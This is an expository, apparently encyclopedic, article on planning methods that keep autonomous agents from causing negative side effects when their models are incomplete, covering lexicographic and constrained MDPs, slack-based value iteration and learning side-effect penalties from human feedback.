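# Planning that limits negative side effects when the model is imperfect: multi-objective methods

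## Task reward, side effects and models that leave things out

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a planner works out in advance what an agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, should do to complete a task. The planner uses a model, which is a formal description of the situations the agent can meet, the actions it can take and their likely results. Any model of a real setting leaves things out. If it omits something that people care about, the agent can follow a plan that is optimal in the model and complete the task, but still do damage, which researchers call a negative side effect. One family of methods treats the task and the damage as two separate objectives and specifies how the planner should trade one off against the other.

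Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, illustrate the problem with a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything that affects speed, but the designer overlooked a rug on the shortest path because rugs don't affect speed. The robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it, even though its plan has no flaw according to the model.

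More careful design would catch some of these omissions, but not all. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives three reasons: side effects are hard to foresee, agents end up working in places unlike those where they were tested, and users differ in what they mind. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a hazard that became known only after people in Asia started using the machines.

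### The planning model

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ that scores each action in each state. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the box-pushing robot, a state might record its position and whether it is pushing the box. With a reward of −1 per step, the quickest route has the highest total reward.

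A policy $\pi: S \to A$ names an action for every state. Its value is the total reward that the agent can expect from following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\middle|\,s_0=s,\pi\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. If a task ends after a limited number of steps, the planner can add up the rewards without discounting them.

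The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, on which most planning algorithms rest:

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^{*}(s')\right]$$

Value iteration, the standard method, starts from a guess at $V^{*}$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side until the values converge. The planner then picks the action that attains the maximum in each state. Every quantity on the right-hand side comes from the model, so an error in the states, transitions or rewards can directly cause errors in the policy.

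### What counts as a negative side effect

Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired, unmodelled effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. In their formal definition, a trajectory $\zeta$ is a sequence of states and actions in an environment $E$. A function $N(\zeta,E)$ gives the probability that the side effect occurs along that trajectory, and a penalty function scores the harm. The penalty function includes a parameter for the user's tolerance, because the same smear on a rug may bother one household and not another. The agent initially has neither function.

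In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) attribute side effects to an incomplete objective rather than an incomplete model. They work in symbolic planning, where a state is a list of facts that hold and a goal is a list of facts that should hold at the end. They define a side effect as any change to the state, good or bad, that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The model may accurately describe a vase and what breaks it, even though the objective doesn't mention vases. The planner can then compare the first and last states of a plan and count the side effects before the robot moves. In the rug example the planner can't do this, and someone has to supply the missing information after deployment.

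The two accounts overlap more than their definitions suggest. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate or incomplete models can also cause side effects, and that their method needs a state description detailed enough to distinguish a broken vase from an intact one. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* drops the assumption that the model matches the world and defines a side effect as a change in the real world, which can include effects the model fails to predict.

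Negative side effects can also come from an incomplete model rather than a faulty objective. In their 2020 overview, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The instruction not to hit obstacles was sound, but the cars' model left out the fact that edging forward startles the birds into moving. Engineers later added it. A negative side effect should therefore be defined as an undesired effect of the agent's actions, beyond the task, that either its model or its objective leaves out.

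The same overview sorts side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car splashes a pedestrian; a car fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Marks on a wall, which someone can repaint; a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A puddle with a dry road around it; puddles on every road to the destination |
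| Frequency | Common or rare | Dirt on rugs is common in a house where rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A box that dirties the rug on every crossing; a robot that sometimes scratches the wall when it slips |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot can detect a scratch and still have no information that the scratch is undesired |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A car that seagulls bring to a halt; a box that arrives over a dirty rug |

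Most of the research concerns side effects that don't prevent the agent from completing its task. The 2022 work considers only those that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and that always occur when the agent takes certain actions in certain states. Its results may therefore support using a method that accepts some dirt on a rug in return for a faster delivery, but they don't show that the method is suitable for a car that might hit someone.

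A side effect is avoidable in an environment $E$ if some policy completes the task with $N(\zeta,E)=0$ on every trajectory it can produce. Otherwise it is unavoidable, as when a rug covers the entire floor, and the planner can at best reduce the harm. The definition doesn't limit how much avoiding a side effect may slow the task, so dirtying a rug still counts as avoidable even if the only path around it takes ten times as long. Saisubramanian and colleagues remark that the user may then prefer to tolerate the dirt.

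Some side effects follow from a single action. Pushing the box over the rug dirties the rug, whatever the robot did before. The 2022 paper calls these effects Markovian, and the states in which they can happen susceptible states. Other effects depend on the whole trajectory. For example, a carpet might survive a few crossings but wear through after fifty. A fixed penalty per crossing can't represent this harm, because the first few crossings do none and the fiftieth ruins the carpet. A penalty of the form $R(s,a)$ can represent it only if the state also contains a count of the crossings. Most planners that score side effects action by action therefore deal with the single-action kind.

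### Three faults of a model

A model can be wrong in its rewards, states or transitions, and fixing one may not help with the others.

A missing reward term is the mildest fault. Suppose the robot's state includes the type of surface under it and the model predicts each move correctly, but the reward function treats rug and bare floor alike. With a penalty added for pushing the box over a rug, the planner can find a route around it.

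When the model lacks a state feature, here the surface type, a bare square and a square under the rug differ only in their coordinates. A person who objects to the robot's action on one square and approves the same action on the other then seems to give contradictory feedback. A planner could store a penalty for each square of this room, but those penalties would not apply to another room and would be wrong as soon as someone moved the rug. An omitted feature can also make a single-action effect look like a trajectory effect, since the harm seems to depend on something other than the present state.

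Wrong transition probabilities can cause side effects even when the features and penalties are right. Suppose every push in the model sends the box straight ahead, but on the real floor one push in ten slides it to the right. A path along the left edge of the rug has no penalty in the model but leaves dirt on the rug in practice. Designers sometimes introduce this fault on purpose by using a reduced model, which ignores some of the possible outcomes of each action so that planning runs faster. When an ignored outcome occurs, the agent has to stop and plan again, possibly in a state where stopping is unsafe. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models (2019)* treats that unsafe pause as a negative side effect. Planning with the full model would reduce the problem but lose the speed, so the paper proposes a portfolio of rules for choosing which outcomes to keep as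 a compromise.

The planning methods address different faults in the model. The 2022 paper's approach keeps the original model's states, actions and transitions and adds a second reward function for the side effect. This corrects a missing reward term, but it does not add features missing from the states or correct errors in the transition probabilities. Robust planning looks for the policy with the best worst-case value over a set of models that might be true. It suits uncertainty about transitions or rewards, provided the set includes the true model. If a feature is missing, someone has to add it to the state description or deal with the problem for the agent, for instance by moving the rug.

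### Two objectives in one plan

Once a penalty is available, the planner has two things to maximise. In the notation of Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, the reward becomes a vector with one entry per objective, and so does the value:

$$\mathbf{R}(s,a)=\big(R_1(s,a),\,R_2(s,a)\big),\qquad \mathbf{V}^{\pi}=\big(V_1^{\pi},\,V_2^{\pi}\big)$$

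Here $R_1$ is the task reward and $R_2$ is the side-effect penalty, written as a negative number so that higher is better for both. The planner can always rank two policies from a given state when each has a single value, but it may not be able to when each has two, because one policy can be faster while the other has a smaller side-effect penalty.

Some comparisons remain easy. A policy $\pi$ Pareto-dominates $\pi'$ if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates:

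$$PF=\{\pi : \text{no } \pi' \text{ has } V_i^{\pi'}\ge V_i^{\pi} \text{ for all } i \text{ and } V_j^{\pi'}>V_j^{\pi} \text{ for some } j\}$$

*Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control (2026)* similarly describes the front as the best trade-offs that the agent can achieve. Someone still has to choose which of these trade-offs the agent should make.

A weighted sum makes the choice by collapsing the vector into one number, with positive weights that add up to 1:

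$$V_{\mathbf{w}}^{\pi}=w_1V_1^{\pi}+w_2V_2^{\pi}$$

A weighted sum is practical because weighting the values gives the same result as weighting the rewards at each step, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP that standard algorithms can solve. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, each weighted by its market price per kilo. There is no market price to set the weight of a dirty rug against seconds of robot time. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, object that weighted sums often take considerable tuning.

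A constrained MDP optimises one objective and puts a ceiling on the other. If $C^{\pi}=-V_2^{\pi}$ is the expected total penalty and $d$ the most that the user will accept, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} V_1^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad C^{\pi}\le d$$

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces (2026)* uses this form, with a single limit on expected cost. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models (2025)* allows several costs, each with its own limit, and considers uncertain transition probabilities. Roijers and colleagues point out that any policy that breaks the limit ranks below every policy that respects it, however much reward it collects. But the limit applies to the average, so a policy with an expected penalty of 5 may cause no harm on nine runs and incur a penalty of 50 on the tenth.

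In a small invented example, the robot stands at a fork where three routes lead to the goal, and it chooses once. Every step costs 1, nothing is random, and the totals are undiscounted. Route A crosses the rug, route B clips a corner of it, and route C goes around it.

| Route | Steps | Total side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 14 | 12 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

The side effect is avoidable, because route C completes the task without it. No route dominates another, so all three lie on the Pareto front. A planner whose model omits the rug can compare the routes only by number of steps, so it takes route A.

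Planners whose models include a penalty for side effects use it in different ways. Some rank the task first and give up a stated amount of task reward, called the slack, to reduce the harm. Others rank safety first, and Rustagi and colleagues let the ranking change with the context, such as the type of road. Others subtract a weighted penalty for the agent's impact on its surroundings. Robust planners prepare for the worst case, and some systems stop to ask a person. Researchers disagree about whether well-chosen weights can do everything that a priority order does, and about what a planner can do when its model has no feature for a side effect.

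## The task comes first: planning with a limit on lost reward

People buy a box-pushing robot to move boxes, so one way to protect the rug is to put that task first. The planner works out how fast the robot could move the boxes if it ignored the rug. The owner decides how much of that speed to give up, and the planner keeps the rug as clean as it can within that limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues take this approach when they treat side effects as a multi-objective MDP with a lexicographic order and slack. In a lexicographic order, the planner uses a lower-ranked objective only to choose among the policies that the higher-ranked objectives allow. The slack is the speed that the owner agrees to give up.

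The main advantage of slack is that it is set in the units of the task, so nobody has to convert dirt into seconds. An owner who can't say how many seconds a clean rug is worth may still know that ten extra seconds per box are acceptable. Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, point out that objectives with different units may be impossible to combine. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) describes a robot that has to reach a goal, monitor one room and keep out of another. Customers rank these objectives differently and may tolerate a loss on one to improve another.

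Slack is also easier to set than a fixed budget. "At most 14 steps" may be impossible in a larger room, but "at most 4 steps more than the fastest route" can be met in any room.

A strict order without slack would be simpler, but it would rarely protect the rug, because the side effect would matter only when two policies tied exactly on the task. Wray and Zilberstein consider such ties very unlikely in practice, so a strict order would often produce the fastest policy regardless of its side effects.

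When the task comes first, the severity of a harm doesn't affect how much time the robot may spend avoiding it. That may be acceptable for dirt on a rug, but it would be a poor basis for protecting pedestrians.

### The lexicographic MDP

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, define the lexicographic MDP. For one fixed order it consists of

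$$\langle S,\,A,\,T,\,(R_1,\dots,R_k),\,(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_{k-1})\rangle$$

The states, actions and transition function are those of an ordinary MDP. The reward functions are listed in order of priority, and $\delta_i\ge 0$ is the slack on objective $i$. The lowest-ranked objective needs no slack, because nothing ranks below it. The full model also lets the order vary with the state, for instance when a driver gets tired.

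The box-pushing robot has two objectives, so there is one slack, $\delta$. The planner minimizes the penalty over policies whose task value is within $\delta$ of the best. It can enforce that limit at every action or once for the whole plan, and the choice affects both the computation and the resulting policy.

### Lexicographic value iteration

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib limit the loss at every action. Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, runs ordinary value iteration once per objective and removes actions between runs.

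1. The planner ignores the side effect and computes the best task value $V_1^{*}(s)$ for every state. It then works out the value of taking each action once and acting optimally for the task afterwards:

$$Q_1(s,a)=R_1(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V_1^{*}(s')$$

2. In each state it keeps only the actions whose loss on the task is at most $\eta$:

$$A_2(s)=\{a\in A:\ \max_{a'}Q_1(s,a')-Q_1(s,a)\le\eta\}$$

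3. It runs value iteration again for the side-effect penalty, using only the actions that remain:

$$V_2(s)=\max_{a\in A_2(s)}\Big[R_2(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V_2(s')\Big]$$

4. The policy takes the action that attains this maximum in each state. If there is a third objective, the planner removes actions again in the same way and repeats the third step with $R_3$.

The best action for the task has a loss of zero, so every state keeps at least one action. The second run is value iteration on an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. Each update multiplies the distance between any two value functions by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge.

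The remaining question is how large $\eta$ can be if the total loss must stay within $\delta$. Let $\pi$ be the final policy and $L(s)=V_1^{*}(s)-V_1^{\pi}(s)$ its total loss on the task from state $s$. Because $\pi$ uses only actions that passed the test,

$$V_1^{*}(s)\le R_1(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V_1^{*}(s')+\eta$$

The value of $\pi$ satisfies the same relation as an equality, with $V_1^{\pi}$ in place of $V_1^{*}$ and no $\eta$. Subtracting one from the other gives

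$$L(s)\le\eta+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\,L(s')$$

The loss from $s$ is therefore at most one allowance now plus the discounted loss from the next state. That loss has the same bound, and so on along the trajectory. The allowances form a geometric series:

$$L(s)\le\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^{2}\eta+\dots=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

Setting $\eta=(1-\gamma)\delta$ makes the right-hand side equal to $\delta$. The guarantee holds from every state, including states that the robot reaches only by accident.

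### The price of a limit on every action

The proof allows for the worst case, in which the agent loses the full allowance at every step forever. This makes the limit much stricter than necessary for a robot with one big decision to make. In the earlier example, the robot chooses once between routes A, B and C, which take 10, 14 and 18 steps. With $\gamma=0.95$, a route of $n$ steps has a discounted cost of $(1-0.95^{n})/0.05$.

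| Route | Discounted task cost | Loss at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.03 | 0 |
| B | 10.25 | 2.22 |
| C | 12.06 | 4.03 |

Suppose the owner sets the slack at 4.04, just enough to cover the reward lost by taking route C. The allowance for each action is then $0.05\times4.04$, or about 0.20. Both detours exceed this allowance at the fork, so the planner removes them, and the robot crosses the rug without using any of its slack. It can't carry over the allowances from steps where it has no choice to make.

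To make route C available under this rule, the owner would have to set the slack at about 80.6. A slack that large would not constrain the robot at all, since even a robot that never reached the goal would have a total discounted cost of only 20. The rule works better when avoiding the side effect adds a little cost at many steps, as on a drive where each junction offers a slightly slower alternative. The rule gets stricter as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and for a task without discounting the formula gives an allowance of zero.

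Wray and colleagues say that this strong bound can be relaxed in practice. The simplest way is to set $\eta=\delta$, which makes route C available. The proof then guarantees only that the total loss is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is twenty times the slack in this example. If the robot met a second fork later, it could take another long detour.

Their test shows how much the relaxation can matter. They planned routes on road maps of ten American cities for a car that could drive itself on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. They allowed 10 seconds of slack on the expected travel time so that the planner would favour those roads. With $\gamma=0.95$, the strong bound would reduce this slack to half a second per junction. The model adds 5 seconds to each road for traffic lights and turns, so the strong bound would usually rule out a detour through one more junction.

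Lexicographic value iteration takes longer than value iteration on a weighted sum, but only by a small factor. On the largest map, New York with 3,608 states, it took 16,219 seconds, compared with 14,522 for the weighted sum. The ratio was highest in Austin, at more than four to one (433 seconds against 99). A version for graphics processors cut the New York run to 526 seconds.

The side-effect penalty does not affect which actions remain available. If crossing the rug had a penalty of 20,000 instead of 20, the robot at the fork would still take route A, even though route C is harmless and within the slack. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, therefore warn that restricting each action locally can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. They credit the result to Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015).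 Li and Sun (2017), in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, make the same criticism of lexicographic value iteration but grant that it works well in practice.

### One limit for the whole plan

Miura and colleagues instead apply the slack to the total loss from the start state. They work with stochastic shortest path problems, which are MDPs with a start state $s_0$, a set of goal states $G$ and costs that the planner adds up without discounting. Let $c_i(s,a)=-R_i(s,a)$ be the cost of an action on objective $i$, and $C_i^{\pi}(s_0)$ the expected total under policy $\pi$. With the task ranked first, the problem is

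$$\min_{\pi}\ C_2^{\pi}(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_1^{\pi}(s_0)-C_1^{*}(s_0)\le\delta$$

where $C_1^{*}(s_0)$ is the lowest achievable task cost. Once the planner knows that number, this is a constrained MDP with the limit on the task and the side effect as the quantity to minimise.

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein solve the general case as a sequence of such problems. The planner minimises the first cost with no limit. It adds $\delta_1$ to that minimum and uses the sum as an upper limit on the first cost while it minimises the second. It then adds $\delta_2$ to the second minimum to set a limit on the second cost, keeps both limits while it minimises the third, and continues down the list. The policy from the last problem is optimal for the whole order.

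A linear program can solve each problem in the chain. Its variables $x_{s,a}$ are the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For two objectives, the second problem is

$$\min_{x\ge0}\ \sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}\,c_2(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a}x_{s,a}-\sum_{s',a'}x_{s',a'}\,T(s',a',s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s=s_0\\ 0 & \text{for every other non-goal state}\end{cases}$$

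$$\sum_{g\in G}\ \sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}\,T(s,a,g)=1$$

$$\sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}\,c_1(s,a)\le C_1^{*}(s_0)+\delta$$

The first constraint requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it, except for the start state, which it leaves one extra time. The second requires the agent to reach a goal exactly once. The last limits the lost reward to the slack. The planner turns the solution into a policy by choosing action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x_{s,a}/\sum_{a'}x_{s,a'}$.

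Miura and colleagues also prove that, under this formulation, an optimal policy exists and reaches the goal with probability 1. They assume that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, and that any policy that might fail to do so has an infinite expected task cost. The fastest policy always satisfies the limit on task cost, so the side-effect problem always has a feasible solution. With a fixed budget, the problem can be infeasible, because the user might set the budget below what any policy can achieve.

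The second condition applies only to the top-ranked cost. The theorem holds even if standing still has no side effect, because standing still has an infinite task cost. Miura and colleagues mention this case because some penalties, such as one for hitting objects, are zero in most states.

The single limit applies to the expected loss from the start state but not to the loss from states the robot reaches along the way. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of slipping into a side corridor. A policy that wastes 400 extra steps there adds only 4 to the expected cost, so it can satisfy a slack of 4. The limit on each action avoids this problem when lexicographic value iteration uses the strong bound, which limits the remaining loss from every state to $\delta$.

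### Why the best policy may toss a coin

An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, but a problem with slack may not. Miura and colleagues give an example with two paths to a goal. The first has a task cost of 0 and a secondary cost of 1, and the second has these costs reversed. With a slack of 0.3, a policy that always makes the same choice must take the first path, so it incurs a secondary cost of 1. A policy that takes the second path with probability 0.3 has an expected task cost of 0.3, which the slack just allows, and lowers the expected secondary cost to 0.7.

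The same thing happens on the three routes, whose penalties are 20, 12 and 0, when the planner adds up their steps without discounting. If the robot chooses them with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ and the slack is 4, the linear program reduces to

$$\min\ 20p_A+12p_B\quad\text{subject to}\quad 10p_A+14p_B+18p_C\le14,\qquad p_A+p_B+p_C=1$$

Route B alone satisfies the limit and has a penalty of 12. A fair coin toss between A and C also averages 14 steps, but its expected penalty is 10, so the best policy never takes route B. The advantage of mixing depends on the slack:

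| Slack (steps) | Best single route | Its penalty | Expected penalty of the best mix of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | A | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | B | 12 | 10 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 5 |
| 8 | C | 0 | 0 |

An owner might not consider the coin toss an improvement. On half of its trips the robot takes 18 steps, 8 more than the fastest route and twice the stated slack. On the other half it drags the box across the rug. The slack and the penalty are both averages. If the owner meant that no trip should run more than 4 steps over, route B is the best choice. Miura and colleagues also accept that a policy without randomisation can be useful when people need to interpret it.

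But finding the best deterministic policy is much harder. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed that it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof uses a 2000 result by Feinberg on constrained MDPs.

A long corridor with many rugs illustrates this. At each rug, the robot can drive straight over or take a detour, which adds some steps but avoids some penalty. A deterministic policy has to choose the detours that avoid the most penalty while keeping the total extra steps within the slack. This is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem about packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. Randomisation makes it easy because the robot can take the detours that avoid the most penalty per extra step, and take the last one only with some probability, so that the expected number of extra steps equals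 the slack.

The need for randomization comes from the slack, not from ranking the objectives. For strictly ordered objectives, Li and Sun give an algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It works backwards from the last step, keeping only the actions that tie for best on every higher objective, and they prove that the resulting deterministic policy is optimal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* also covers strict orders, giving learning algorithms with convergence proofs for agents that start without a model.

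In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) derive strict lexicographic MDPs from axioms about rational preference. They similarly show that optimal policies in these MDPs keep many desirable properties of ordinary MDPs, while optimal policies in constrained MDPs do not. A planner needs positive slack to act on the lower objective at all, but with that slack it is solving constrained MDPs and takes on their difficulties.

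### Tests of the two kinds of slack

Miura and colleagues compared optimal randomised policies with the deterministic policies of lexicographic value iteration in three domains.

- In RaceTrack, a car drives from a start line to a finish line and can change its speed in each direction by at most one unit per step. The costs, in order, are the time taken, changes of velocity and entry into unsafe locations.
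- In SearchRescue, a vehicle on a grid has to find a survivor and bring her to safety. One survivor is at a known location, and others may be at locations where the vehicle has not yet looked. Time ranks above fuel.
- In the third domain, a hybrid car in western Massachusetts chooses its route and decides when to run its petrol engine. Travel time ranks above energy use, which ranks above the number of times the engine switches on or off.

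In SearchRescue, the policies from lexicographic value iteration jumped from one balance of time and fuel to another as the slack grew, much as the best single route does in the example above. The optimal policies made finer trade-offs. On one of the three racetracks, lexicographic value iteration gave up no time for the other objectives, but its scores on them did not differ significantly from the optimal policy's. On the other two tracks, both methods reached similar values, but lexicographic value iteration's fluctuated more. Results for the hybrid car showed a similar trend.

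The gap between the methods was therefore modest on these problems, though in theory it has no upper limit. However, the comparison tested the relaxed rule, because it set the allowance for each action equal to the slack for the whole plan. Without discounting, the strong bound would have left lexicographic value iteration no slack.

The study also addresses planning speed. The linear program covers every state in the model, including many that no sensible policy would visit, so Miura and colleagues replace it with a heuristic search called I-dual. The search starts from $s_0$ and solves a small linear program over the states generated so far. It treats states at the edge as temporary goals, each with an estimate of the remaining cost. It then expands the edge states that the current solution would visit and solves the program again. The final policy is optimal if the estimates never exceed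 the true costs.

They also sped up this search by reusing work from the first problem in the chain. That problem has no constraints, so an established search algorithm such as LAO* or LRTDP can solve it. While solving it, the algorithm can also compute lower bounds on the other costs, which I-dual then uses as estimates. The planning times on the racetracks, with a slack of 1 on each higher-ranked objective, were as follows:

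| Track | Full linear program | I-dual | LRTDP, then I-dual | LAO*, then I-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 813 s (74,636 states) | 30 s (4,401) | 51 s (4,297) | 26 s (3,429) |
| sym | 142 s (61,862 states) | 193 s (8,830) | 67 s (3,338) | 48 s (3,803) |
| track1 | 85 s (14,270 states) | 187 s (8,601) | 80 s (7,980) | 81 s (7,818) |

The search saves a lot of time when it can ignore most of the model, as on the blank track. On track1, it had to generate more than half of the states, and repeatedly solving small programs took up most of the time saved.

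The difference between the full linear program and the search methods is largest on SearchRescue. On 5-by-5 grids, the full linear program solved no instance within an hour of processor time and 2 gigabytes of memory. With a known survivor at distance 3 and uncertainty about half of the locations, the model had about 88 million states, but the search methods generated only about 3,300 to 6,000 on average and solved 26 to 28 of the 30 random instances. With the survivor at distance 4 and uncertainty about three quarters of the locations, they solved 17 to 21.

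These results show that optimal planning with slack is feasible on fairly large models. They provide little evidence about how well the method limits negative side effects, because the planner knew every cost from the start in all three domains.

### When the agent cannot observe the full state

A robot may not be sure whether the surface ahead is rug or bare floor. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) represents this uncertainty with a belief, a set of probabilities over the possible states, which the agent updates after every action and observation. Wray and Zilberstein extend lexicographic value iteration to POMDPs with one fixed order of objectives. The planner removes actions at each belief instead of each state, and the allowance $\eta=(1-\gamma)\delta$ still keeps the total loss within $\delta$.

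There are infinitely many beliefs, so practical planners compute values only at a sample of them. This adds an approximation error, which Wray and Zilberstein subtract from the allowance:

$$\eta=\max\left\{0,\ (1-\gamma)\delta-\frac{R^{\max}-R^{\min}}{1-\gamma}\,\rho\right\}$$

Here $R^{\max}$ and $R^{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for the given objective, and $\rho$ is the largest distance from any possible belief to the nearest sampled one. For the box-pushing robot, with $\gamma=0.95$, a slack of 4.04 and rewards between −1 and 0, the allowance falls to zero unless $\rho$ is below about 0.01. The sample would have to be very dense before the guarantee let the robot give up any reward to avoid the rug. Computing $\rho$ exactly requires solving a linear program, so Wray and Zilberstein use an estimate, which can be too low. The allowance may then be larger than their proof permits.

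They tested the method on the same ten cities, with a sensor that correctly identified whether the driver was attentive or tired 75% of the time. The planner ranked travel time first and autonomous driving second. On a graphics processor, it took 8 seconds for a map of Denver with 176 states and about 40 minutes for a map of Boston with 2,228 states. After adjusting for the number of planning steps, the graphics processor was 195 to 585 times as fast as an ordinary processor on the eight cities where they ran both.

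### Newer solvers

Recent work on lexicographic planning still removes actions one state at a time. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, extend the method to harms where the worst single step matters more than the total. An ordinary Bellman equation can't handle such a cost, because the best action depends on the worst step so far. They therefore add the running maximum $\lambda$ to the state:

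$$J(s,\lambda)=\min_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J\big(s',\max\{\lambda,c(s,a,s')\}\big)$$

They rank this worst-step cost first and the ordinary total cost second. With this ranking, the agent may circle forever among low-cost states, because another step of the same cost doesn't raise the maximum. To prevent this, they limit the number of steps and add a large penalty for missing the goal. In one small gridworld, every step cost 20 except at two gateways, which cost 90 and 30, and the planner chose the gateway that cost 30.

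Like Wray and colleagues, they keep an action if its value is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. Without discounting, the earlier geometric-series argument bounds the total loss over $H$ steps by $H\varepsilon$. With that experiment's limit of 200 steps, a user who wanted to lose at most 4 in total would have to set $\varepsilon$ to 0.02, which would again rule out even a single detour that loses a lot of reward.

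Better solvers for constrained MDPs could improve the chain that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein proposed, since every problem in it after the first is a constrained MDP. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) presents one candidate. Lagrangian methods penalize breaking a limit, and they alternate between adjusting the penalty and adjusting the policy. With many of these methods, only the average of all the policies produced is guaranteed to approach the optimum, which is awkward when a robot needs a single policy to run. Last-iterate convergence means that the final policy also approaches the optimum.

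*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, from 2025, is more relevant for owners who don't want a robot to randomize its choices. It lists deterministic policies under several limits on expected cost among the cases that had no known polynomial-time algorithm, and studies when good approximations are possible. A planner with three ranked objectives faces this case in the last problem of its chain, which has two limits.

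## Learning the cost of side effects after deployment

In the earlier tests of lexicographic planning, the planner was given every cost in advance. A robot new to a home has no information about whether the owner minds dirt on the rug. In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) proposed a way for the robot to learn the penalty for such side effects during use. They extended the method in 2022.

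The method assumes that the best policy for the task in the robot's model is also the best policy for the task in the real environment. The designers have already tested this part of the model, so the robot leaves it unchanged and stores what it learns about side effects in a second reward function. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that changing the original reward would require extensive new testing, because the change could introduce new risks. They would change it only for harms serious enough to justify taking the robot out of service.

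### From feedback to a new plan

The method has three steps:

1. The robot collects feedback about which actions do harm in which states.
2. It fits a function $R_N(s,a)$ that predicts the penalty for every state and action, including those that the feedback didn't cover.
3. It plans again, with the task ranked first, $R_N$ ranked second and a slack $\delta$ on the task.

The robot needs only a person's objection and its own action and state at the time, so it doesn't have to detect the dirt itself.

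The second step lets the robot apply limited feedback to a whole house. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They try random settings for the forest and keep those with the lowest error on data held back from training. In their box-pushing test, the forest learns from only two features of the state: whether the robot is pushing the box and the type of surface under it. It doesn't use the robot's coordinates, so an objection at one corner of a rug applies to the whole rug and to similar rugs in other rooms. This works only if the state includes the features that cause the harm.

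The method also needs the harm to be mild, to occur every time the robot takes the action in that state, to appear immediately and to leave the task possible. If the owner finds a scratch hours later, nobody can tell the robot which action caused it. Saisubramanian and colleagues allow one model state to stand for several real situations with different levels of harm, and the robot then learns the average penalty. They assume that people answer immediately and without mistakes.

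### Sources of feedback and their biases

The robot can get feedback in six ways. In the table, $k$ is a fixed penalty for any action the robot believes is unacceptable. In the experiments, $k$ is the largest penalty in the problem.

| Source | What happens | What the robot records |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The robot picks states and actions at random, and a person gives the exact penalty for each | The true penalty |
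| Strict approval | The robot picks states and actions at random, and a person rejects every harmful action | $k$ for rejected actions, 0 for the rest |
| Lenient approval | As above, but the person rejects only severely harmful actions | $k$ for severe harm, 0 for mild harm or none |
| Corrections | The robot follows its fastest policy while a person watches, stops it before harm and names a better action | $k$ for every action except the correction in that state, 0 for actions that the person lets pass |
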